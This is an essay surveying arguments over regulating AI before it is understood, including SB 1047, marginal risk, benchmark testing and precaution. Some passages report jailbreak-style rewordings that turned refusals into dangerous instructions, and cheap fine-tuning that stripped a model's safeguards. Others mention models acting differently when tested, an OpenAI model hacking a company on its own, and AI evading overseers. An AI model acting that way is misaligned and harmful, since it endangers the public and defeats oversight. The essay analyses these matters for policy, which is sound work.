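# Must AI be understood before it is regulated?

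## The problem of regulating a technology that is not yet understood

AI regulation is the laws and official rules on how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares seven jurisdictions and reports that China, the European Union and South Korea had enacted such rules by February 2025. Brazil was still debating a bill, and the United States had just revoked an executive order on AI.

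Much of the argument about regulating AI concerns timing. Some people hold that a government cannot regulate AI well until it knows what the systems can do and what harm they cause. Others expect that by then its rules will come too late. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, raised both concerns in July 2026, when a scientific panel of 40 experts delivered its first report. "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand", he said, but he also warned that the consequences of waiting were getting worse (United Nations, 2026).

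The dispute is mostly about general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of tasks and whose uses are not fixed when it is built. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, describes how developers make such systems. They feed very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers whenever the output is wrong. Developers do not write instructions for each task. The trained network is called a model, and the most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

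### Why a lending model or a drug is easier

A bank's lending model has one task, estimating how likely an applicant is to repay. The bank chose the task, knows what data go in, and can see from repayments within a few years whether the estimates were any good. US bank regulators had guidance on examining credit-scoring models from 1997 until April 2026, when they replaced it along with their broader guidance on banks' models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, tells banks to check that a model is conceptually sound and to analyse its outcomes. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces things like text and images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They plan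 to ask for information about how banks use them. The exclusion has little legal effect because the guidance isn't binding, but it does show that the regulators were not confident enough to extend the guidance to these systems.

Drugs have more varied uses than loan formulas, since doctors also prescribe them for conditions that the label does not mention. But the maker names a condition and a dose, and a randomised trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) contrast medicine, where policy can rely on such trials, with AI, where they judge the science of evaluation to be immature.

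Nobody specifies which medical condition a chatbot is meant to treat. One chatbot conversation in four is reportedly about health or wellness, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The same systems help clinicians with paperwork and answer people seeking a diagnosis, and a factual error matters far more in the second case. Many other firms can also build products on one model, so its developer may never learn of a particular use, let alone test for it.

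Capabilities raise a similar difficulty, because developers discover some of them only after training. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), calls it "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, as the news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains. Two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access.

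The institute had tracked AI hacking skills since 2023 and had seen them improve fast, so it was reasonable to expect a further gain. But the trend did not indicate what level this particular model would reach, and a rule about dangerous hacking ability depends on that level.

### What "understanding AI" can mean

People who say that nobody understands AI may be thinking of any of four things, and they often do not say which.

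People who say AI is not yet understood may be referring to what a model can do. A capability is something an AI system can do under some conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. This makes a capability's presence much easier to prove than its absence.

People who say AI is not yet understood may be referring to how models work inside. Models contain billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. In older safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical standard of reliability before anyone may rely on it. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet offer that kind of assurance for AI.

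Understanding AI also means knowing how people use it, which requires studying people more than machines. Laboratory work on a model could not have shown how many of its users wanted medical advice.

Finally, they may mean that the harm AI causes is not understood. The evidence is incomplete even for harms that nobody disputes. There are well-documented cases of criminals using AI for scams and blackmail, but few systematic figures on how often this happens.

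Understanding one aspect of an AI system does not guarantee understanding of the others. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so someone who knew only the scores would have thought the two kinds of model equally safe.

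How much understanding a government needs, and what kind, depends on the rule. A government can ban the use of AI to make sexual images of children without a theory of neural networks, because the harm is plain. It may well need such a theory for a rule that a model must never deceive its users, since a model can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Nobody, inside the companies or out, can fully explain a frontier model's outputs. But developers know what data they trained it on, what safety problems arose during development and how it performed on their internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some of the ignorance that governments complain of therefore comes from a lack of access to what developers already know, which more research by outsiders would not necessarily fix.

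### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Lack of knowledge also comes in degrees. Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their odds. A bank with long records, for example, knows roughly what share of its borrowers will default.

Under uncertainty, people know what the possible outcomes are but not how likely each one is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new technology, gives the example of a fishery. Everyone knows that too large a catch will ruin the stock, but nobody knows where that limit lies. The article adds, following the researchers Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, that political pressure tends to resolve such doubts optimistically, so fleets overfish even where it is illegal.

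Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes are unknown. When engineers first put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators, around 1930, nobody had thought of damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome, so the engineers did not weigh it.

AI presents all three. A developer can measure how often a model gets a fixed set of questions wrong, which makes error an ordinary risk, at least for those questions. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. The outcome in that case is easy to name, but nobody knows its probability. Bengio and colleagues also warn of "unknown unknowns" that no safeguard is designed to address.

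People can agree that the risk from AI cannot be estimated and still disagree about what a government should do. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at nearly all mental work) are not meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against. They conclude that policymakers should not act on such estimates. Someone else could accept their premise and conclude that a society that cannot estimate the risk should take precautions against it.

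### Three statements of the problem

The best-known version of the general problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can still change its course but does not know enough about the harm it will do to justify trying. Once the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

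A technology's effects mostly appear as people adopt it on a large scale and arrange their lives and businesses around it, so regulators learn about them when a great many people already have an interest in keeping things as they are. The benefits also tend to arrive quickly and go to identifiable buyers and sellers, while the harms tend to be delayed, spread thinly and unforeseen, which gives a technology's defenders a head start over its critics. Drivers, for example, had bought millions of polluting cars before governments made manufacturers clean up the exhaust.

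But the exhaust did get cleaner. *Social Control of Technological Risks* looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds Collingridge's tension real but often manageable, above all where a new technology does its damage by a familiar route. A novel factory process still gives off substances whose behaviour in air and water chemists already understand. The record is worse where the harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, and where the technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI has both features, so the successes of pollution control are only limited comfort. (Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma hopeless, and his advice was to prefer decisions that stay easy to correct.)

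The pacing problem is the narrower complaint that a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. For example, some existing rules set a developer's duties by how much computation went into training a model, but developers have since found ways to get better results by using more computation when the model is answering. A quicker legislature would ease this problem but not Collingridge's, because a parliament can pass an ill-informed law quickly. The two problems do aggravate each other. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring the internet to a billion users, while ChatGPT had 100 million in two months, and over a billion people now use conversational AI every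 week. If people come to depend on a technology that quickly, the period in which it is easy to change will be short.

In AI policy, this difficulty is usually called the evidence dilemma, a term from the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition attributes the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress. Measures that governments take early, on limited evidence, "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". Waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities leap suddenly.

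The 2026 edition puts more weight on how slowly evidence about risks emerges. It takes a graver view of acting early, which may entrench ineffective interventions or even introduce harmful ones, and a slightly milder view of delay, which "can leave society vulnerable". The word "entrench" extends the power half of Collingridge's dilemma to regulation, because people can come to depend on a bad rule just as they do on a bad technology. The UN panel's version of July 2026 warns that the evidence may arrive too late to use but does not mention the risks of acting early. When someone cites the evidence dilemma in support of a policy, it is worth asking which version they mean.

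### Rules on what developers do and rules on how they work

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation, whereas all three statements treat it as a single thing that a government does early or late. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation governs how they work, through duties to test, document and report. They give the example of food, where banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

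Banning an ingredient takes more knowledge than requiring a label. To ban an ingredient sensibly, officials need grounds for thinking that it harms people and some idea of what manufacturers will use instead, whereas to require a label they need only decide which facts are worth having. In AI, a rule against deploying certain models in certain ways is like the ingredient ban, and a duty to register any model that costs more than a set amount to develop is like the label.

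Nutrition labels are a less encouraging precedent than they seem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces US labels to a 1973 Food and Drug Administration proposal and describes a system that has since left much to private companies, with critics accusing the authorities of giving up on enforcement. If nobody checks a label, it may be wrong, and the buyer has little remedy. Process rules produce knowledge only if somebody verifies what firms report.

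The two kinds are also not always distinct. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, it limited the preview to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The purpose of the request was to gather information, but while it lasted it also restricted what OpenAI did with its product.

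People who have thought about the problem give four main answers. Some would hold off on new limits on AI until researchers can show what harm it adds and which measures would reduce it. Some would act first, because they think certain harms are too serious or too permanent to wait for proof. Others would use regulation to learn about the technology, requiring developers to test their models and disclose the results so that later limits can be based on evidence. And some would write rules that do not need a full description of the technology, for example by making a firm liable for the damage its model does, regardless of how the model works.

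## The case for understanding AI before regulating it

People who would delay new limits on AI have different reasons. Some want data on how people use it. Some want strong evidence of a risk before a government adopts a costly rule. Others think that safety tests cannot show how a model will behave in ordinary use, because nobody knows what drives its behaviour. And some doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of a new technology well enough to legislate for them.

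These arguments differ in the knowledge they require and the rules they would delay. None strictly requires a full account of what AI systems can do, so proving such an account impossible would not refute them. The researchers who base their arguments on use and testing also want some regulation now.

### Data on how people use AI

In January 2024 Brookings, a think tank in Washington, published *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*, by researchers who had developed ways of checking AI models for bias. Those checks suited a model with one job, such as assessing loan applicants, because the researchers knew in advance where harm might arise, but they did not know what to check in a chatbot.

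The researchers give hiring as an example. An employer might ask a chatbot to rate applications, much as older software did, or to summarise what interviewers wrote about each candidate. Candidates may use one for cover letters, and former managers for references. An auditor who gave the chatbot matching applications from men and women would find any bias in the ratings, but would not learn whether the summaries play down women's strengths. The auditor would not think to check the summaries without knowing that employers ask for them. The researchers say that regulators without data on use are "shooting in the dark".

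The researchers want governments to require some organizations to disclose how they use AI. US federal agencies already had to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and a 2023 Senate bill would have required financial firms to report which tasks they most often gave to AI. The researchers suggest extending such duties to other highly regulized industries. These reports would still leave out private individuals, who may not admit to criminal or embarrassing uses in a survey. Only developers can see the full range of uses, because they hold logs of users' conversations. The researchers therefore ask them to publish findings from these logs while protecting users' privacy.

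This argument would require only a good census of uses, not a theory of how models work or a list of everything they can do. Until regulators had the census, they would hold back rules that prescribe tests for particular harms, but they could impose reporting duties at once. The argument also fits a common view of what AI law should target. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target use cases and their impact rather than a system's technical specification. A regulator following this advice has to find out what the use cases are.

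But a census of AI uses shows what is common, and some of the worst misuses would be rare. A person planning a biological attack would be hard to spot among a billion users, or might run a downloaded model on a private computer, where no developer keeps a log. A regulator would learn more about that kind of danger by testing what a model can do. Uses also change as models improve. A census taken when the commentary appeared would have found little serious hacking, because the best models were still poor at it.

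The researchers also rely on companies to share the most valuable data voluntarily, though they admit that companies may want to keep it from competitors. A government could require developers to hand it over, and nothing in the researchers' argument is a reason not to.

### Strong evidence before "highly committal" policy

In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign a bill on the most powerful AI models, 17 researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Arvind Narayanan, published a short statement on what evidence such laws need. In that statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warn that significant legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do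 more harm than good.

They define neither "highly committal" nor "high", but their recommendations give some idea of what they mean. They favour transparency requirements for advanced models, a system for reporting harms after release, and laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities, and they think a registry of capable models might help. The policies that must wait are presumably those that restrict what companies may build or release, or that impose heavy penalties.

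In one sentence of the statement, the researchers set a much higher standard, calling a "comprehensive understanding of AI risks" the "necessary foundation for effective policy". They then list risks ranging from discrimination and scams to biological weapons. Taken literally, this standard would postpone nearly all AI policy, including some of their own proposals. It is also hard to reconcile with their main practical idea, a blueprint that sets out in advance how policy should respond to particular conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about how likely AI is to cause large cyberattacks could still agree on what to do if a model proved able to carry them out. The argument is more defensible in this form, which requires good evidence about only one danger at a time.

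Transformer, a publication on AI policy, replied that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe, since getting it would mean living through one. This reply is decisive against anyone who counts only past harm as evidence, but weaker against Bommasani and colleagues, who also accept laboratory tests. Transformer noted that their blueprint closely resembles if-then commitments, which are promises that certain safeguards will apply once a model shows a named capability. Its main worry was that if legislators start work only when a model shows the capability, and then take two years, the law may come too late. Others, including Casper and colleagues, suspect that some demands for evidence are simply a way to delay regulation.

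The standard is also incomplete, because Bommasani and colleagues say how much evidence a government needs to act on a risk, but not how much it needs to leave one alone. If both choices can do serious damage, it isn't obvious why only acting should have to meet a high standard.

### The veto of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm caused by models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have needed a way to switch those models off.

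Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, five days after the researchers' statement. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) declined to "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the phrase, but it suggests a study of how capabilities are developing and where they are heading. People who want AI to be understood before it is regulated often cite this passage.

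The rest of the message gives them less support. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, which is close to what the bill would have required. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by how much money and computing power went into them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous and that the public might get a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. More research could settle whether a model's size predicts its danger, and Bommasani and colleagues had said that no solid evidence supported the size thresholds in existing rules. But a governor who thinks a law should depend on the setting in which people use AI would object to SB 1047 however much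 research there was. In a statement from his office, Wiener rejected any implication that the bill lacked a basis in evidence and said that leading AI experts had helped to craft it.

With the veto, Newsom enlisted Li and other researchers to produce the missing analysis, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting California report in June 2025. They took no position on any particular bill, but they rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They also included modelling, simulations, historical cases and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and recommended policies that would generate more evidence. By that summer, the best-known advocates of evidence-based AI policy were not asking governments to do nothing. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*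 (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* by several of the same researchers, repeated that policy must help to produce scientific evidence as well as draw on it.

### Marginal risk

The September 2024 statement also recommends that researchers measure marginal risk, which is the risk an AI system adds compared with what people could already do without it, for example with a search engine. If a chatbot explains how to pick a lock, and a hundred websites already do the same, the chatbot adds very little risk.

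The method comes from work on open models, whose trained networks anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which can be illustrated with scams that use a cloned voice. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who would clone whose voice and what they would hope to get. The analyst then assesses the damage such scams do without open models and identifies existing defences, such as a bank's call-back checks. The last three steps are to gather evidence on how much open models add to the damage, judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and state the assumptions and doubts behind the answer.

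Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found that the research was insufficient to establish how much risk open models add beyond that of existing technologies, and that some of the disagreement among experts arose because studies had covered different steps.

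The method is useful because it stops people from blaming AI for old problems and sometimes shows that the remedy lies elsewhere. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) used this kind of reasoning against a draft of the California report. It argued that malware and voice cloning predate frontier models, and that there was no evidence the models had been "a game-changer" for any such threat. But a finding that AI adds little risk applies only to the models examined, and Claude Mythos Preview, which is skilled at hacking, appeared just over a year after the March 2025 review.

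The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. The framework lets an analyst compare an open model either with closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, or with older technology. An open model may add little beyond what a closed one of equal ability offers, even though both add a great deal beyond a search engine. Comparing each model with its predecessor causes a similar problem. If ten models in a row each raised the number of successful attacks by 10 per cent, no single release would look alarming, but attacks would have risen to about 2.6 times their original number.

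Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used the concept of marginal risk to argue against new AI law. Fortune (2024) called him "a particularly forceful voice" among the investors who opposed SB 1047. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) accepts that existing law applies to AI and would depart from it only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems".

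Kapoor and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the amount of risk added, but Casado uses it to mean "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental shift in policy, as internet worms once did. If AI doubled the money people lose to fraud, that would be a large marginal risk by the researchers' definition but might not be one at all by Casado's, because fraud is old and already illegal. His definition is therefore much harder to meet, although he presents it as the approach that top academics had proposed. He also leaves out the transparency requirements and the early-warning system that they wanted straight away.

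Casado's evidence was that people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Fears that fake videos would distort the 2024 US election had not come true either. These were fair points against particular predictions, but they don't justify his further claim that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". If research on marginal risk is too limited to show that AI is dangerous, it can't show that AI is safe either. The models he had in mind are also now about two years old.

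His firm, a16z, invests in AI companies and gains if they face fewer rules. That is a reason to check his definitions, though it doesn't make him wrong. The firm has kept to the position in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which says that any new law on harms from AI should focus on marginal risk.

### Safety tests without a theory

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem object specifically to rules that require a model to pass a safety test before release (Stanovsky, Keydar et al., 2025). They think legislators picture such tests as something like crash tests for cars. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can be confident that it will withstand one at any lower speed, because they know what determines the outcome, chiefly the car's speed, acceleration and construction.

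No comparable theory connects a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with what it does after release. A model can score well without mastering the task by exploiting accidental features of the questions, which researchers call shortcuts. Since nobody knows which features of a request determine the response, nobody can tell from a good score which other requests the model will handle well.

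To show how fragile the scores are, the researchers selected ten requests from each of 16 categories in a published benchmark of 5,694 dangerous requests, on which a model does well by refusing. They presented each of the 160 requests in 20 versions, with changes to things like capitalization and the phrasing of the instructions but the same harmful content. They ran these on 11 models and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each of the 35,200 responses was a refusal.

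For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points (8 of the 160 requests) between the best and worst versions. For Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by 20 points (32 requests). In some cases, changing a few characters turned a refusal into dangerous instructions.

The models were small and old. They had between 7 and 70 billion adjustable numbers, and Mixtral dates from 2023, so the results give no figure for the frontier models of late 2026. Comparing the best and worst of 20 versions also shows the extremes rather than the typical difference, and the automated judge makes some mistakes. When the researchers compared versions in pairs, a median of 11 pairs out of 45 differed by more than chance would explain. That is too many to dismiss, though it is a minority. The experiment shows that a score from a single wording can mislead. A regulator could address this by requiring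 tests with many wordings and looking at the worst result.

The argument about theory is more serious, because however many wordings testers try, others will remain untested. Yet people can generalise from a test without a theory. A drug trial can show that a medicine works in patients like those who took part, even if nobody knows how it works. Similarly, testers who drew their requests at random from real use could estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers to people like its current users. They would need the data that the Brookings researchers asked for. The estimate would no longer hold when use changed. Testers could also learn little from it about an attacker who keeps rewording a request until the model complies, so Stanovsky and colleagues' point still holds for attackers.

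They propose two tiers of regulation that officials could set up without waiting to learn how models work. In high-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and legal decisions, the law would require a human overseer, and auditors would examine what the system did in use. In lower-risk applications, such as summarising documents or generating images, companies would have to provide warnings and disclaimers, much as a 1960 US law requires labels on hazardous household products.

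So the argument requires a great deal of understanding, in effect a causal theory of how models behave, but only before officials rely on a benchmark score to certify a model as safe. The proposed alternative works poorly for the researchers' own examples. Their test requests are ones a person might type into an ordinary chatbot, which has both high-risk and low-risk uses. A disclaimer would not stop the chatbot from helping a drug smuggler, and no company could put a human overseer on every conversation. The researchers also acknowledge that overseers can end up giving approval without scrutiny.

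### The limits of foresight

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes the broadest case for waiting in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", an essay in Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*. He writes that from movable type to the internet, "nobody has ever foreseen the outcome" of new technology, least of all for society and politics. Historians still disagree about whether the industrial revolution helped or hindered democracy. *Cochrane's Law*, by chandsooran, quotes the essay at length, including its question of whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 "without killing air travel in the process".

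The economist Daron Acemoglu had argued that because disruption has unforeseen consequences, society should pay more attention to where innovation is heading. In a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane agrees that the consequences cannot be foreseen, but concludes that regulators therefore cannot do anything about them in advance. He would rely instead on competition, the rule of law and institutions that fix problems as they occur.

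In July 2026 several hundred economists, AI researchers and people from the industry signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI might transform the economy faster than the industrial revolution did, and that people "must act now to understand" its economics and to build guardrails and institutions (Fortune, 2026). Cochrane answered in a podcast interview with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that it is absurd to steer a technology while admitting ignorance of what it will do. He argued that anyone who wants to regulate should first document a market failure, then show that a rule would fix it, and also consider how the rule might fail. He was especially wary of making companies get official approval before they release a model, because chatbots are a means of communication and he expects governments with that power to censor them.

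Cochrane is most persuasive about broad social effects, such as what AI will do to employment or democracy. He is less persuasive about hazards in a particular product, because testers can find out whether a model can break into a computer network without predicting the course of politics. He also makes forecasts of his own, writing in the essay that "there has always been time to learn" and that AI "will follow the same path". He accepts one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that people cannot foresee a technology's effects, but rejects the other half, that control gets harder once the effects are plain. His argument requires that AI won't become harder to control once its effects are plain, but he can't know this if nobody can foresee where a technology is going.

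It is also unclear what evidence would satisfy Cochrane. His interviewer mentioned research that found an apparent fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Cochrane called this "anecdotal", suggested other causes and pointed to a US unemployment rate of 4.1 per cent. He may be right about the cause, but "wait and see" is a policy only if its supporters say what evidence would lead them to act. FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026) asks for "clear evidence of widespread economic harm" but doesn't say how much harm would count as widespread. Economic statistics also would not reveal a danger such as a biological attack.

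Cochrane's test for regulation may be easier to pass than he suggests. Economists say market failures can arise when sellers know much more about a product than buyers do, or when its use injures people who had no part in the sale. AI developers keep much of what they know about their models to themselves, and the victim of an AI-assisted hack may never have used the model. A disclosure rule could pass his test without anyone forecasting what AI will do to society.

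Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that no legislature can gather the scattered, changing, local information it would need to write detailed rules for a technology. Legislatures that try end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized", and cumbersome procedures then make the rules hard to update. He prefers general law, which forbids fraud or compensates injury whatever tool is involved. This argument gives little support to understanding AI before regulating it. If the information is too scattered for any legislature to collect, more research will not fix that, and Dickinson expects new law for new technology to be rare.

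### Whether restriction preserves ignorance

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (October 2026), by a chartered engineer who writes as prof serious, accepts that engineers should work under codes and regulations, some with criminal penalties, but objects to rules based on conjecture about what AI might do. It also argues, as Cochrane does not, that regulation may prevent the experiments people need in order to understand a risk. Lawmakers restrict AI because they are unsure what it will do, and the restrictions keep them unsure, which the engineer calls a "circularity".

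A ban could create this kind of loop. If a government banned AI from giving medical advice because nobody knew how often the advice was wrong, nobody would find out how patients fare when they follow it. The ban could then last indefinitely because the original reason for it would remain. But the engineer gives no example of an AI rule that has had this effect, and whether a rule does depends on what it forbids. A requirement to test models adds to knowledge. A temporary limit on release can too if officials use the time to assess the model, which was the purpose of OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6. The public also learns little from an unrestricted release if the developer keeps the usage logs private. The circularity argument therefore applies to bans on use and research, especially those with no end date, but barely to requirements to test and report.

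The engineer also worries that if lawmakers act early, technical systems built to comply with a rule may outlast the reason for it, and that lawmakers may take false comfort from having done something. The essay instead proposes an observatory with technical staff, access to data on how people use AI, reports of incidents and near misses, and a channel for complaints from those affected. It would have direct access to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, the economics blogger geekway argued similarly that the July statement should have called for the capability to respond quickly instead of guardrails and steering.

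Including near misses makes this approach stronger than waiting for harm, because officials could act on a failed attack or a bad test result before anyone was hurt. But the observatory would need a good deal of regulation to work. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold usage data, so somebody would probably have to compel them to share it. The bodies that act on its warnings would need legal authority to alter or restrict products, and legislators would have to grant that authority before they knew which harms it would be used against.

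## The case for acting before the risks are known

People who want governments to act early usually argue that some of the harms AI could do would be very large and irreversible. They add that evidence of such a harm may appear only when the harm occurs, so a lack of evidence is no reason to delay.

Many of the harms blamed on AI can be remedied afterwards. A bank that finds bias in its lending model can replace the model and compensate the applicants. But no law can bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic, and a developer that lets the public download a model cannot recall the copies. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an MIT experiment that involves both dangers. Participants asked a model that Meta had trained, at an estimated cost of $5 million, how to get live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The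 researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues concede that the instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. The experiment shows that safeguards can be cheap to remove, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is.

Evidence may not have to arrive with the harm, since tests and near misses can reveal a dangerous ability earlier. In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into another AI company on its own, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). But a warning helps only if somebody notices it in time, and the next danger may be of a different kind.

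Arbel and colleagues add that it may be unreasonable to expect a detailed account of the harm. People can predict that modern chess software will beat or draw with any human, but they can't predict its moves, because if they could, they would play as well as the software. Similarly, researchers might have grounds to think that a very capable AI system could evade its overseers, even if they can't say how. The comparison is fair in that people can predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. But people are confident about chess software because it has won a great many games, and there is no such record of AI systems escaping human control.

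Even if this argument is sound, it shows only that uncertainty about the risks doesn't justify delay, not that any particular rule would reduce the danger or have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks.

### The precautionary principle

Governments accepted this modest conclusion for environmental policy in 1992, in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. Lawyers call this a weak form of the precautionary principle, because it rules out uncertainty as a reason for delay but leaves governments to decide what to do. Most people who want AI to be understood before it is regulated could accept this form, as Governor Newsom in effect did when he vetoed SB 1047.

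The strong form shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that a product is safe before releasing it. Any remaining doubt counts against the developer. Many countries regulate new medicines roughly this way.

Under the strong form, a frontier AI developer would have to prove its model safe. It would probably fail, however careful it had been, because nobody can yet give that kind of assurance about a frontier model. The requirement would therefore work as a ban until the science improved. Some people would welcome one. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. When others argue that nobody understands these systems well enough to regulate them, supporters of the strong form will reply that the same lack of understanding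 is a reason not to release them.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a strong version of the principle forbids them all. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market for lack of proof may leave patients to die of the disease. Criminals could misuse a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, but the owners of a network could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. A principle that forbids both releasing and withholding the model gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they apply the principle only to the dangers that already worry them.

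Sunstein still saw a role for precaution. Arbel and colleagues quote his suggestion that the precautionary principle could become an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", for cases where a risk may be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. This version no longer forbids everything, since most options do not threaten a catastrophe. But it is a clear guide only if the possible catastrophes are mostly on one side of the decision. Someone who wants AI to develop quickly can point out that a pandemic might kill millions of people whom better AI would have saved.

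In *The Precautionary Principle*, Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues (2014) apply the principle's strong burden of proof only to risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. If a society keeps taking even a small chance of ruin, it will eventually be ruined. They leave all other risks to ordinary risk management, including nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is limited. They count genetically modified crops as a risk of ruin because the crops can spread.

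Genetically modified crops show why it matters which risks are classed as ruinous. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no substantiated evidence that the modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. That finding does not address the risk of a rare ecological collapse, but it should make people hesitate before classing a technology as ruinous on theoretical grounds alone. In AI, help with engineering a pandemic plainly belongs in that class, while a biased hiring tool does not. Mass unemployment is harder to place, because it could affect the whole economy at once, but a government could still respond afterwards.

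### Choosing by the worst case

Arbel and colleagues turn precaution into a decision rule called maximin. A regulator following it picks the policy whose worst plausible outcome is least bad.

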